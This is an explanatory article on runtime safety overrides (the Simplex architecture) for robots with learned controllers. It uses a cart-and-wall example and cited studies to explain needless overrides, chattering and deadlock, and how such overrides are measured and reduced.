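# Over-conservatism, chattering and performance loss when a safety system overrides a learned robot controller

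## What is a runtime override, and in what ways can it fail while staying safe?

A runtime override is a safety mechanism that replaces or alters a controller's commands while the machine is running. Engineers use it on robots, aircraft and vehicles whose main controller performs well but is too complicated to verify in advance. That controller is now often a neural network, trained by trial and error or by copying demonstrations. The system usually has three parts. The *learned controller* does the task. The *backup controller*, which is much simpler and verified beforehand, keeps the machine out of danger. The *monitor* sits between these two and the motors, and selects which controller's command to pass on at every check. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture.

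An override can meet every guarantee its designers proved and still make the robot perform poorly. The robot may brake unnecessarily, shudder, or stand in a corridor until someone retrieves it.

### From software upgrades to neural networks

Simplex began as a way to upgrade feedback-control and radar systems safely while they were running, and had nothing to do with machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described factories that kept outdated software because people were afraid to change it. In one anecdote, a research department demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the whole process down.

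The standard protection against faults at the time was to run identical software on several computers and take a majority vote. This does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it even when the new version is better. If they upgrade two, those two outvote the third even when the new version has a bug. Sha and his co-authors proposed letting the old and new controllers give different commands, as long as both kept the plant within stated safety limits. A trusted safety controller would stand by where a plant could not simply fail safe. They built a demonstration in which a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that topples without constant correction, and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran. By their account, the changes could improve the balancing but could not degrade it.

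In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process and worked through the control questions it raised. Sha (2001) summed up the general principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008) described the approach as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

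Sha (2008) illustrates the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a programmer has proved that bubble sort, a slow method, always sorts correctly, and also has a much faster program that nobody can verify. The programmer can still use the fast program, provided it can only rearrange the list and not add, change or delete items. A quick pass over the result shows whether the items are in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the final output is correct even if the fast program is faulty.

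A robot's commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a given steering angle is "correct". Sha's monitor instead checks whether the simple controller could still handle the state that follows the command. It rejects the command if the simple controller might not be able to, and otherwise lets it through, whether or not the command is correct.

A runtime override makes an unverified controller usable because the safety argument rests on the monitor and the backup, so it holds for any learned controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that verification therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This saves a lot of work when developers keep retraining a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues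 still want some confidence in the main controller, however, and the NASA recommendations in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) keep all the ordinary assurance requirements for the complex function.

In the early examples, the backup could do the job, so performance stayed acceptable after an override. Bubble sort can sort a list, and the old factory controller can make the product. In Sha's aviation example, the Boeing 777's secondary controller derives from the control laws of the 747, which fly an aeroplane well. Many robot backups don't provide that level of performance. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put a monitor around neural networks on a pendulum and a wheeled rover. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, they describe the typical safe controller as a simple halting procedure or some operation from classical control, so a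 robot that switches to its backup may just stop. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, note that designers typically build backups without considering performance objectives.

### A cart, a wall and the recoverable set

For example, a cart drives straight toward a wall at up to 2 m/s. Its learned controller can accelerate at 2 m/s². Its backup controller can only brake at 2 m/s² until the cart stops. The monitor checks every 0.1 s.

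Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the stopping distance for a backup of this type on a ground rover. From speed *v*, with braking *a*, it is

*v*² / (2*a*).

At full speed, the cart needs 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 m to stop, which takes one second, or ten checks. At half that speed, it needs a quarter of the distance, 0.25 m.

A cart that is 0.8 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s has not crashed yet, but it will, even if the backup controller takes over now. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup can still prevent a collision, not just whether one has happened. The *recoverable set* is the set of states from which the backup can keep the robot safe indefinitely. By definition, it includes no unsafe state, and a robot that starts inside it under the backup's control never leaves it. For the cart, the set contains every combination of speed *v*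 and distance *d* for which *v*²/4 is less than *d*. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains the definition in terms of inertia. A moving body takes time to respond, and the set has to leave the backup that time.

The recoverable set depends on the backup as much as on the robot. If the cart's brakes were twice as strong, it would need 0.5 m to stop instead of 1 m, so the set would grow without any change to the learned controller. The cart's whole set can be calculated with one line of algebra. For a real robot with many joints, or with wheels that slip, engineers usually can't compute the set exactly, so they use a smaller one that they can prove safe. Using a set larger than the true one would be dangerous. But a set that is too small forces the monitor to switch too early, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) observe in *Context-dependent Runtime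 Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*.

### When control passes, and when it comes back

The *trigger rule* is the condition under which control passes from the learned controller to the backup. It has to look ahead. The cart covers up to 0.2 m between checks, so a monitor that waited until exactly 1 m remained could find at its next check that the moment had passed. Phan and colleagues list several ways to build in the necessary foresight:

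- Shrink the recoverable set by the most that the state can change in one time step, and fire whenever the robot is outside the smaller set.
- Simulate the learned controller's command for one step, and fire if the result lies outside the recoverable set.
- Compute every state the robot could reach within one step, and fire if any of them lies outside.

The first method is easy to run, but it ignores the command the learned controller proposes, so it treats a command to slow down the same as a command to speed up. Simulation can distinguish between them, but it needs a model that predicts a single outcome. When the robot's motion is uncertain, the third method covers all the possible outcomes, and it triggers sooner as the uncertainty grows.

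The *return rule* is the condition under which control returns to the learned controller. The traditional design had no such rule, so after the monitor switches, the backup "remains in control forever", as Phan and colleagues put it. That is tolerable in a factory, where the plant keeps running under the old software while engineers repair the new, but for the cart a single trigger ends the mission.

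Later designs let the learned controller resume. Phan and colleagues tried two rules for returning control. One simulates the learned controller for a number of steps and returns control only if the trigger would not activate during any of them. The other waits until the robot is a set distance from the trigger boundary. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), which studies a parcel robot for pavements about 2 m wide, adds a time condition. Control returns only when the next predicted state is safe and the backup has been in charge for a minimum time.

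Phan and colleagues emphasise that the choice of return rule does not affect safety, provided that control never returns to the learned controller in a state where the trigger would fire immediately. They are right, but this freedom causes much of the trouble with overrides, because the return rule largely determines what a robot does after an override and the safety proof barely constrains it.

### Switching controllers or correcting the command

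The overrides discussed so far *switch*, meaning the monitor discards the learned command and sends the backup's command instead. A second kind, the *correcting filter*, keeps the learned command and changes it only as much as safety requires. It is usually based on a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set. The filter passes only commands that keep this function from decreasing faster than a permitted rate.

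Suppose the cart's learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² when braking at 0.5 m/s² would be enough to stay safe. A switching monitor hands control to the backup, which always brakes at the full 2 m/s², while a filter brakes at 0.5 m/s². Blending is a middle course that applies a weighted average of the two controllers' outputs, shifting the weight toward the backup as danger approaches. In a 2026 comparison of these designs, Jäger and colleagues find blends hard to prove safe and note that a proof covering every state may require the backup to step in before it has to. They also list rapid toggling near the edge of the safe set among the weaknesses of filters.

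### Three failures that break no safety rule

The cart can now go wrong without ever touching the wall.

The safety system can brake far too early. At 2 m/s and 5 m from the wall, the cart has five times the distance it needs to stop. The monitor still hands control to the backup, perhaps because its designers could prove only a small part of the recoverable set, or because they assumed a wet floor. This is a *needless override*, an override in a situation that would have stayed safe without it. As a result, the cart arrives late or never works in a usable strip of floor.

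An override can also make the cart jerk. Suppose the monitor's speed limit is tighter than the brakes require, and the learned controller regains control as soon as the cart is within the limit. The cart crosses the limit at 2 m/s, and the backup brakes for one interval, slowing it to 1.8 m/s. The learned controller then takes over, accelerates to 2 m/s and crosses the limit again. This switching, called *chattering*, can flip the command between full braking and full acceleration as often as ten times a second, and it resumes at lower speeds as the wall gets closer.

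The cart may also stop 3 m short of the wall, with its task unfinished, and never start again. If the monitor has no return rule, the backup keeps the brakes on permanently. A return rule may not help much. If it requires evidence that the learned controller will act safely, and that controller keeps issuing the same rejected command to speed toward the wall, that evidence never appears and the brakes stay on. A lasting state that is safe but allows no progress is a *deadlock*.

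The safety proof rules out none of these failures. It assumes that the robot starts inside the recoverable set. At each check, the monitor passes the learned command if it leads to another state in the set. Otherwise, the monitor applies the backup's command, which by definition keeps the robot in the set. Either way, the robot is still in the set at the next check, where the same reasoning applies, so it never leaves. The proof holds however often the monitor intervenes, however rapidly the learned and backup commands alternate, and whether or not the robot gets anywhere. It would hold even for a monitor that rejected every learned command from power-up. The cart parked 3 m from the wall, for example, stays safe indefinitely because its stopping distance is zero.

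Computer scientists separate *safety*, the guarantee that nothing bad ever happens, from *liveness*, the guarantee that something good eventually does. The Simplex proof covers only safety, so anything else people want from the robot needs additional requirements. Hobbs and colleagues give the override a second objective, to keep its output as close as possible to the main controller's command where this does not conflict with safety. Brat and Pai recommend that an override be "benign", meaning among other things that it does not interfere harmfully with the system it monitors, and that switching back and forth should not introduce instability. They also accept that a more safety-critical function may justify more false alarms, which implies that some needless overrides are acceptable.

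Of the three failures, chattering is the most likely to undermine the safety proof. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable if the designer does not handle the switching properly, and Jäger and colleagues (2025) make the same point about controllers that are each stable alone. A proof covers a mathematical model of the robot. If that model leaves out the lag in a brake or the wear on a motor, a command that reverses ten times a second is likely to make the robot behave differently from the model, and the proof may not hold.

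Some recent designs account for lost performance from the outset. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) automatically generate switching logic to maximise the time that the high-performance controller is in control, subject to the constraint that the logic is proven correct.

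## How are needless overrides and lost performance measured?

Maderbacher and colleagues maximise time in control, but a cart can score well on this measure and still shudder or arrive late, so researchers use other measures too. They can calculate most of these from a log that records, at every check, the command the learned controller proposed and the command that reached the motors. To tell whether an override was needless, they also have to work out what the robot would have done without it, because the log doesn't record that.

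### Counting and sizing overrides

The simplest measure is the *intervention rate*, the share of time steps at which the safety system overrides the learned controller. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) and *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) both average it over runs, and the latter counts stops and requests for human help as interventions. With a switching monitor, the intervention rate is the share of time the backup controller is in control. The *number of overrides* is more ambiguous, because people can count either each unbroken stretch of overriding or each check at which the system overrides. Half a second of braking by the cart is one override by the first method and five by the second.

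Correcting filters are harder to score because they may change a command only slightly. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) proposed formulas for scoring them in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, and noted that earlier work had described chattering only in words. Let *u*ₖ be the command that reaches the motors at check *k*, *c*ₖ the learned command minus *u*ₖ, and Δ*t* the time between checks.

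- *Size of corrections*: √( Σ ‖*c*ₖ‖² ), summed over all checks.
- *Number of corrections*: the number of checks at which ‖*c*ₖ‖ / ‖*u*ₖ‖ is at least some tolerance, 10% in their experiments.
- *Largest correction*: the maximum of ‖*c*ₖ‖ over the run.
- *Rate of change of the command*: √( Σ ‖(*u*ₖ − *u*ₖ₋₁) / Δ*t*‖² ), the usual measure of chattering.

The double bars mean the size of the command. For a robot with several motors, the formulas also weight each motor's share.

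The cart example shows how these measures differ. Suppose the cart drives for one second, which spans ten checks, and the learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² throughout. The backup brakes at 2 m/s² for five of the checks, either in one block at the end or at every other check.

| Measure | One block of braking | Braking at every other check |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 50% | 50% |
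| Size of corrections | 8.9 m/s² | 8.9 m/s² |
| Largest correction | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Number of switches | 1 | 9 |
| Rate of change of the command | 40 m/s³ | 120 m/s³ |

Only the measures in the last two rows detect chattering. Switches are easy to count, but the count doesn't reflect how far apart the two commands are, and it means little for a filter that never hands over control. The rate of change covers both cases. However, it also rises when a learned controller swerves for good reason, so Pizarro Bejarano and his coauthors also calculate it for the unfiltered controller.

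The other measures also have limitations. The intervention rate counts a slight nudge and full braking equally. The measure of correction size gives the same value for one correction of 4 m/s² as for sixteen corrections of 1 m/s². A single faulty sensor reading can determine the largest correction. The two summed measures also grow with the length of the run, so longer runs look worse.

A safety filter can improve on one measure and get worse on another, so a lower intervention rate alone doesn't show that a filter is gentler. In the drone flights of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the filter that cut the rate of change by 80% made 194 corrections, compared with 76 for the standard filter. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in 2,400 simulated cruise-control runs per method. The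 adaptive filter changed 6.63% of commands, compared with 8.11% for a standard filter based on a control barrier function, and kept the required following distance throughout 94.3% of runs instead of 74.4%. But its average correction was slightly larger and the ride was rougher, with 95th-percentile jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) rising from 2.64 to 3.24 m/s³.

Small corrections can be less safe than larger ones. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares several responses to a robot carrying metal too close to a battery's terminals. Filters that stayed close to the learned command left the payload near the edge of the danger zone. They were considerably more hazardous than backing away, with no measurable gain in task success.

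### Comparing runs with and without the override

Lost performance is easiest to measure by running the same controller on the same task with and without the override. The difference in task time, success rate or reward is the performance lost to the override.

Suppose the cart has to travel 100 m down a corridor at 2 m/s, which takes 50 s. A needless override brakes it to a standstill, and it then accelerates back to full speed. Braking and accelerating each take 1 s and cover 1 m, so the cart takes 2 s to cover 2 m that it would otherwise have crossed in 1 s. Each stop therefore adds 1 s, and ten stops lengthen the run by a fifth, to 60 s. If a person has to walk over and restart the cart, a single stop could add more time than all ten of these.

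*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to a robot hand that turns objects in its grip. The simulation ran 1,024 hands with 50 goals each and recorded goals reached, objects dropped and the typical size of the filter's corrections. When the object was a rubber duck, one setting of the filter halved the drops and kept the success rate within one percentage point of the unfiltered controller's. At a similar drop rate, an older type of filter had a success rate 9 percentage points lower.

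Success rates may not reflect delays. In the robot trials of *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), controllers succeeded about 80% of the time both with and without the safety filter. But according to the same paper, a controller usually needs a few seconds to recover, which lengthens the average task.

Corrections add up along a drone's flight path, so totals from a completed flight and an abandoned one are not comparable. In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone descending through windy gates from 26 starting points. One filter was safe in every run but never reached the goal, because it flew the drone out of the arena within 0.35 s and never brought it back. They therefore compared totals only on the 13 starts from which every method with any successes had succeeded. This is fair, but it leaves out the starts from which at least one of those methods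 failed, so the success rates have to be reported with the totals.

### Finding out what would have happened

Suppose a monitor brakes a cart 5 m from a wall, and the cart stops safely. The log looks the same whether the learned controller was about to brake anyway or about to hit the wall, so the safe stop can't prove that the override was needless. *Physical AI* (2026) argues that, in general, an alarm is not false just because an intervention then prevented the failure, and that counting false alarms requires independent evidence of whether a failure was coming.

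One way to judge whether an override was needed is to simulate what would have happened without it. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall and colleagues (2020) did this for takeovers by human test drivers of Waymo's self-driving cars. They started each simulation with the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover, then ran the same version of the software for a few seconds. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, they replaced that path with a model of how a person would have reacted. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but most of these drivers were not trying to avoid a crash, since only a tiny fraction of takeovers were related to safety. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive, because the results depend on the model of other people's behaviour.

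In simulation, researchers can switch the override off and repeat the run. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) sent simulated vehicles through a junction 100 times with and without a filter. With three, four and five vehicles, the unfiltered controller had collisions in 4, 12 and 15 runs. The filter prevented all of them but intervened in 8, 21 and 38 runs, so at least 4, 9 and 23 of those runs would have ended without a collision anyway. The number of needless overrides may be higher, because a run that needed one override may also contain others that it did not need.

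Park, Sung and Ahn also set a stricter standard. Their ideal filter intervenes only when no safe path would remain after the learned command. By this standard, an override can be premature even if the learned controller would eventually have crashed. For example, a cart that never brakes by itself will need an override before it reaches the wall, but an override at 1.5 m is too early. To test for premature overrides, they placed a simulated robot at every point of a fine grid and counted the points where the filter intervened. Two versions of the filter, which searched for escape routes differently, intervened at 4,672 and 5,730 points. The more cautious version therefore intervened at at least 1,058 points where the other had found an escape route.

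Another method is to run the monitor in *shadow mode*, where it records alarms but nothing acts on them. If the robot succeeds, every alarm in that run was needless. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses successful shadow runs to set the threshold for a household robot's monitor, so that the chance of a needless intervention in a run stays below a chosen level. The guarantee covers only the first intervention, because after that the robot is on a different path and the shadow run no longer shows what would have happened.

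The most thorough method is to restore a saved state and try several responses from it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm and its controller every eight or ten steps. They ran the simulation several times from each saved state, either letting the learned controller continue or playing a fixed recovery movement first. In 14 of 66 failed runs of one controller, the arm had at some point been in a state from which continuing would probably have succeeded. That number rose to 34 when the arm could either continue or use the recovery movement. So whether an override is worthwhile depends partly on what the robot does next.

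This test works only if a restored run matches the original. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved states and reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly. In a further test, however, they found that the camera noise in some runs did not match, and they corrected this before repeating the affected branches. Nobody can restore a physical robot and its surroundings this precisely, so on hardware the comparison has to rely on repeated trials or a model.

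### Why most overrides can be needless even with a good monitor

When danger is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly needless overrides. Suppose 1 check in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches every dangerous check but also fires on 1% of the safe ones. Out of a million checks, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are safe. The monitor fires 100 times correctly and 9,999 times needlessly, so about 99% of its overrides are needless. For only half of its overrides to be needless, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

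The share of alarms that are false also depends on the detector's threshold. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) tests a failure detector on 2,772 recorded runs of a robot arm, 135 of which failed. At a strict threshold, the detector flagged 80% of the failures and 2.0% of the successes, so about a third of its alarms were false. At a looser threshold, it flagged 96% of the failures and 6.1% of the successes, and more than half of its alarms were false. When the detector controlled the robot, it missed only 29 failures in 30,000 runs, but the paper notes that this does not show how often its interventions were necessary.

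False-alarm rates per check and per run differ greatly. The cart makes 500 checks in 50 s, so a monitor that fires needlessly on 1% of them does so about five times per run. If false alarms were independent, keeping the chance of any needless override in a run to 5% would require a rate of about 1 in 10,000 checks. In practice they tend to cluster, because the situation barely changes between neighbouring checks.

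How many false alarms a robot can afford depends on what they cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and his co-authors derive a break-even rate for a monitor that stops a failing attempt and starts again. In simplified form it is

*f*\* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *S* / *L*,

where *p* is the share of runs that fail, *S* is the average saving per failed run from stopping early, and *L* is the extra cost of a needless restart. One monitor watched for a lack of progress. For it, *p* was 13.7%, *S* was 0.079 and *L* was 1.24, with both costs measured in resets. The break-even rate was therefore about 1%, but the monitor fired on 7.25% of successful runs, so the robot would have done better with no monitor at all. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the start could afford false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of successful runs.

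These figures apply to a robot whose failures are harmless. All 262 failures in the experiment were attempts that ran out of time, so *S* includes only wasted minutes. If a failure could injure someone or break the arm, *S* would be much larger, and many more needless overrides would be worth accepting.

### Why a low override count is not a goal

A monitor that never fires gets the best possible score for both needless overrides and intervention rate, since both are zero. Engineers can make any monitor fire less often by raising its alarm threshold. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds only to minimise cost, five of their eight combinations of monitor and response never fired on the test runs.

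Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, warn that raising alarm thresholds merely to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. An updated controller may take the robot into new situations and change the signals that the monitor relies on, so the old threshold may no longer fit. They also warn that frequent corrections can make an unsafe controller look safe, so they call for logs that record proposed and executed actions separately.

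Counting safety violations has a similar weakness, since a cart that touches the wall at walking pace counts the same as one that hits it at full speed. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, criticise a common method of adjusting safety margins because it responds the same way to a near-miss and a catastrophe. They limit both how often violations occur and their average cost.

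Anyone comparing two overrides should therefore report the number and severity of safety violations along with task success and task time. Runs with and without the override should start from the same conditions, and the results should include runs that never finished. The intervention rate should be reported with the rate of change of the command, because improving either one can worsen the other, and the unfiltered controller's rate of change should be included for comparison. Any estimate of needless overrides should be accompanied by the method used, the unit (per check or per run) and the frequency of real danger. The thresholds, safety margins and calibration data also need to be public, so that readers can tell whether overrides fell because the monitor improved or because it became less sensitive.

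## Why do overrides fire when nothing was about to go wrong, and how can that be reduced?

A monitor has to act before anyone can tell what the learned controller would have done next. To keep its guarantee, it must account for the worst command the controller could send, the weakest braking the floor might allow and the largest error in the robot's position all occurring at once. These rarely coincide, so the monitor often interrupts runs that would have ended safely.

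### How cautious assumptions add up

The cart needs 1.0 m to stop from 2 m/s. A monitor with perfect information and no delay could leave the learned controller in charge until the wall was exactly 1.0 m away, but a real monitor has to fire sooner.

Suppose the designers allow two check intervals, 0.2 s in all, before the brakes take hold: one until the next check, and one for the backup's command to take effect. (SOTER, a framework for programming robots, also looks two periods ahead.) The safety argument has to hold for any learned controller, so the designers also assume that the cart accelerates at its full 2 m/s² throughout. From speed *v*, it then covers 0.2*v* + 0.04 metres and gains 0.4 m/s before it starts to brake. The *trigger distance*, at which the monitor must take over, is therefore

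*T*(*v*) = 0.2*v* + 0.04 + (*v* + 0.4)² / 4.

At 2 m/s this comes to 1.88 m. If a dusty floor might reduce braking to 1.5 m/s², the 4 in the last term becomes a 3, and the distance rises to 2.36 m. Allowing for a possible position error of 0.1 m brings it to 2.46 m.

| Assumption added | Trigger distance at 2 m/s | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| The cart brakes at 2 m/s² immediately | 1.00 m | – |
| It holds its speed for 0.2 s first | 1.40 m | 0.40 m |
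| It accelerates during those 0.2 s | 1.88 m | 0.48 m |
| It brakes at only 1.5 m/s² | 2.36 m | 0.48 m |
| Its measured position is wrong by 0.1 m | 2.46 m | 0.10 m |

Each assumption is reasonable, but together they multiply the distance by two and a half. Their effects also compound. Weaker brakes would add 0.33 m if the cart held its speed, but they add 0.48 m because the cart may have sped up first.

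Suppose the learned controller begins to brake at 1.2 m/s² when the cart is 2.4 m from the wall. The cart would stop after 1.67 m, with 0.7 m to spare, but the monitor would already have taken over. The extra distance the monitor requires also slows the cart near the wall. At 1 m away, the brakes could stop the cart from 2 m/s, but the monitor permits only about 1 m/s.

The easiest remedy is to guarantee a limit that the monitor would otherwise have to assume. A trusted speed limiter that holds the cart to 2 m/s removes the need to allow for acceleration, which cuts the distance from 1.88 m to 1.40 m. Halving the check interval to 0.05 s cuts it to 1.42 m, but gives the monitor half as long to finish its calculations. Designers still have to show that their chosen interval is short enough. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*,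 Nigam and Talcott (2023) treat this as a separate verification problem from whether the robot recovers within a set time. They generate proofs for both automatically, using a solver that handles logic and arithmetic together.

### Recoverable sets that are smaller than they need to be

Even with exact sensors and no delay, a monitor fires early if its designers have approximated the recoverable set too crudely. One standard method uses an energy-like function that falls steadily while the backup is in control, and approximates the set as an ellipsoid of low-energy states. The monitor can check whether a state lies in the ellipsoid with one short calculation, but the true set may be curved or lopsided, so the ellipsoid can leave out recoverable states. In their 2026 paper, Jäger and colleagues add that if one energy function has to work in every operating condition, the worst condition shrinks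 the set for all of them.

Other methods surround all the states the robot could be in with a simple shape, such as a box, and move the box forward in time. At each step, the new box must enclose a curved set of states, so it also includes states that the robot can't reach. This surplus, which engineers call the wrapping effect, accumulates until the box touches an obstacle that the robot would have missed.

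Better mathematics doesn't prevent the unnecessary overrides caused by a weak backup, such as one that can only brake on a robot that can also steer. A cart 0.8 m from the wall might easily turn into a side aisle, but a monitor that relies on a braking backup has to treat that state as unrecoverable.

Requiring too fast a recovery can also shrink the set. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), backups that had to restore an inverted pendulum within 1 s could do so only from regions so small that the backups were unusable. The working versions have deadlines of 2 s and 2.5 s. In the paper's aircraft example, a longer deadline also reduced computation, because backups with 2.5 s to recover could run as rarely as every 300 ms, compared with every 120 ms for a 1 s deadline.

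A short prediction horizon has a similar effect. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three related methods, defines the recoverable set as the states from which the backup keeps the robot safe for *T* seconds and has it in a target region at the end. Suppose the cart's target is a standstill and *T* is 0.5 s. Braking at 2 m/s² for half a second removes only 1 m/s, so the set excludes every state above 1 m/s, even 100 m from the wall. The horizon has to cover the slowest recovery, which for this cart takes 1 s. A longer horizon takes more computation and gives the wrapping effect more time to build up.

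### Alarms that respond to something other than danger

Noise can trigger false overrides even when the monitor's recoverable set is accurate. The pavement robot of Jäger and colleagues estimates how sharply its path bends by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. With 5 waypoints on either side, the estimate follows the path closely, but sensor noise causes false overrides. Using 30 suppresses the noise but risks underestimating a sudden bend and reacting too late. The team used 30 on the physical robot and still recorded a false override lasting one control period, when the navigation software replanned the path and the estimated curvature jumped.

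Some monitors fire when the learned controller's input looks unlike its training data. A neural network can handle many such inputs, so these monitors may stop a robot that is driving well. A more direct test is to predict whether the robot will break a particular safety rule in the next few seconds, although that prediction needs its own error margin.

False alarms reduce performance most when the override rule *latches*, meaning that it never returns control after a breach. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the monitor responds to a fault with a stored sequence of commands that brings the system back to a verified region. The backup then stays in control "for all future time". This makes sense if the learned controller is broken, but not if the breach was a brief disturbance.

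### Computing the recoverable set while the robot runs

A recoverable set computed in advance has to cover every situation the robot might meet, but during a run the monitor only has to determine whether the backup could recover from the current state. Computing this anew at each check removes much of the caution without weakening the guarantee, as long as the computation finishes in time.

Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022), in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, did this on two 700 g quadrotors. They started with a small region of states around a safe formation, within which their backup provably keeps the drones. At every update, an onboard computer then works through these steps:

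1. It computes boxes that contain every state the backup could lead to over the next second, whatever the disturbances within stated bounds.
2. It looks for a moment at which the whole box fits inside the small verified region. If there is one, the present state is recoverable, even if it lies well outside that region.
3. It changes the drones' commands as little as necessary to keep such a moment available.

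The backup may never fly the drones, because it is only needed to show that they have a way back to safety. In the flight test, an unsafe controller sent both drones toward the same point, and the filter kept them apart.

Such boxes are usually slow to compute. Llanes and his co-authors separated the equations of motion into parts that push each variable up and parts that push it down, so that a single simulation of a system twice the size yields both corners of the box. They also checked only nine moments within the one-second horizon, clustered around the best moment from the previous update. Most updates took 2.5–3.0 ms, which fits within the 10 ms between steps of a control loop that ran 100 times a second.

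The guarantee holds for any learned controller, as long as disturbances stay within the bounds. In the experiment, the bounds on unexpected acceleration were at most 0.0001 m/s², far less than a gust of wind would cause. The flight shows that the method is fast, but not how early the filter would fire with realistic bounds, which would make the boxes larger. The amount of computation also grows steeply with the number of variables, because the filter checks every corner of a box and each additional variable doubles the number of corners. The two drones, which flew in a vertical plane, need eight variables and 256 corners. A system with 16 variables would need 65,536 corners.

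*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier design that doesn't need a verified backup. At each step, an unverified backup proposes a complete plan that begins with the learned controller's command. The monitor checks the plan by simulation, or by computing reachable sets if the motion is uncertain. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and sends its first command to the motors. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last plan it stored. A faulty backup can't cause a collision because its unsafe plans never reach the motors.

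For the cart, each plan would consist of one interval of the learned command followed by full braking. At 2 m/s, the monitor would reject a command to accelerate if the wall was less than 1.42 m away. The limit would be 1.20 m for a command to hold speed and 1.00 m for a command to brake fully. The rule that gave 1.88 m uses that distance for all three commands.

Mehmood et al. prove that the system is safe if its first stored plan is safe and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. They also prove a property they call transparency. The monitor never overrides a learned controller that sends only recoverable commands, provided that the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real backups and monitors don't fully meet these conditions, and when the backup misses a safe plan, the monitor overrides the controller needlessly.

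In one simulation, four aircraft crossed a circle with a required separation of 1,500 ft. An existing collision-avoidance system, used directly, kept them at least 5,342 ft apart. When the same system served as the backup in the new design, the aircraft passed 1,600 ft apart and bent their paths much less. With three aircraft, two came within 175 ft of each other when the existing system was used directly, while the new design kept them 1,602 ft apart. In a test with 12 robots, the monitor rejected plans 10 times, and every robot still reached its target. The smallest gap was 1.724 units, against a limit of 1.7. These narrow margins are evidence of fewer needless overrides, but they leave little room for anything missing from the model.

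Computing time depends on the robot or aircraft being modelled. A reachability check for seven simple robots took 1.5–2 ms on a laptop. The aircraft model ran about 55 times faster than real time for a single aircraft. One processor handling 15 aircraft could therefore simulate roughly 7 s of flight for each one in a two-second decision period, which may not be enough to complete a plan. Since the monitor treats a late answer as a rejection, slow computation can cause needless overrides.

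### Fitting the set to the path ahead

Jäger and colleagues avoid most of the online computation by doing the most demanding part in advance. Their pavement robot must stay within 1 m of its path, and its backup recovers less easily where the path bends sharply. They divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and calculate a separate recoverable region for each. During a run, the monitor identifies the curvatures that the robot could meet before a recovery finishes, and keeps only the states that lie in all the corresponding regions. A robot on a straight stretch is therefore no longer limited to states from which it could recover on a hairpin bend.

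The monitor also has two backup controllers. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from a larger region, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. The learned controller may continue as long as either backup could take over. In 1,000 simulated runs per set-up, the main controller's steering was reversed for three seconds. The monitor switched at an average of 0.41 m from the path with the slow backup, 0.39 m with the fast one and 0.44 m with both. No run exceeded the 1 m limit. Using both backups therefore gave the learned controller only about 3–5 cm more room on average than using one.

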